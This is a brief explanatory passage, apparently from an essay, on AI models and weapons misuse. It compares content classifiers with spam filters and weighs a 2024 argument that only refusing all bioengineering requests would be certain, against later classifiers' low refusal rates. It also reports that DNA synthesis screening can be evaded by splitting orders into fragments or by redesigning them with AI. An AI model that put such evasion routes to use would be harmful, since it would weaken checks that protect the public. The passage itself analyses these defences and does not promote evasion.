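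The economics of spam are nearly irrelevant when someone asks an AI for help making a weapon. He may need only a few answers and no profit, and there is no recipient to report him. Banning him after he has the instructions is too late. But a content classifier has advantages here that spam filters lacked, because few honest people need the restricted details, and verified access can serve those who do. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in 2024 that a model could be certain not to help a bioterrorist only if it refused all bioengineering requests. The low refusal rate of Anthropic's later classifiers suggests that a narrower line is possible, at least for people outside chemistry and biology.

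An attacker also has to obtain materials, and companies that make DNA to order can check the customer and the sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that orders split into fragments or redesigned with AI can evade this screening, and that no binding verification system covers DNA synthesis or access to models. How much AI adds to the danger is also uncertain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports that an expert assessment, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, found that general-purpose models can give detailed laboratory instructions, but that practical barriers to producing an effective weapon remain.
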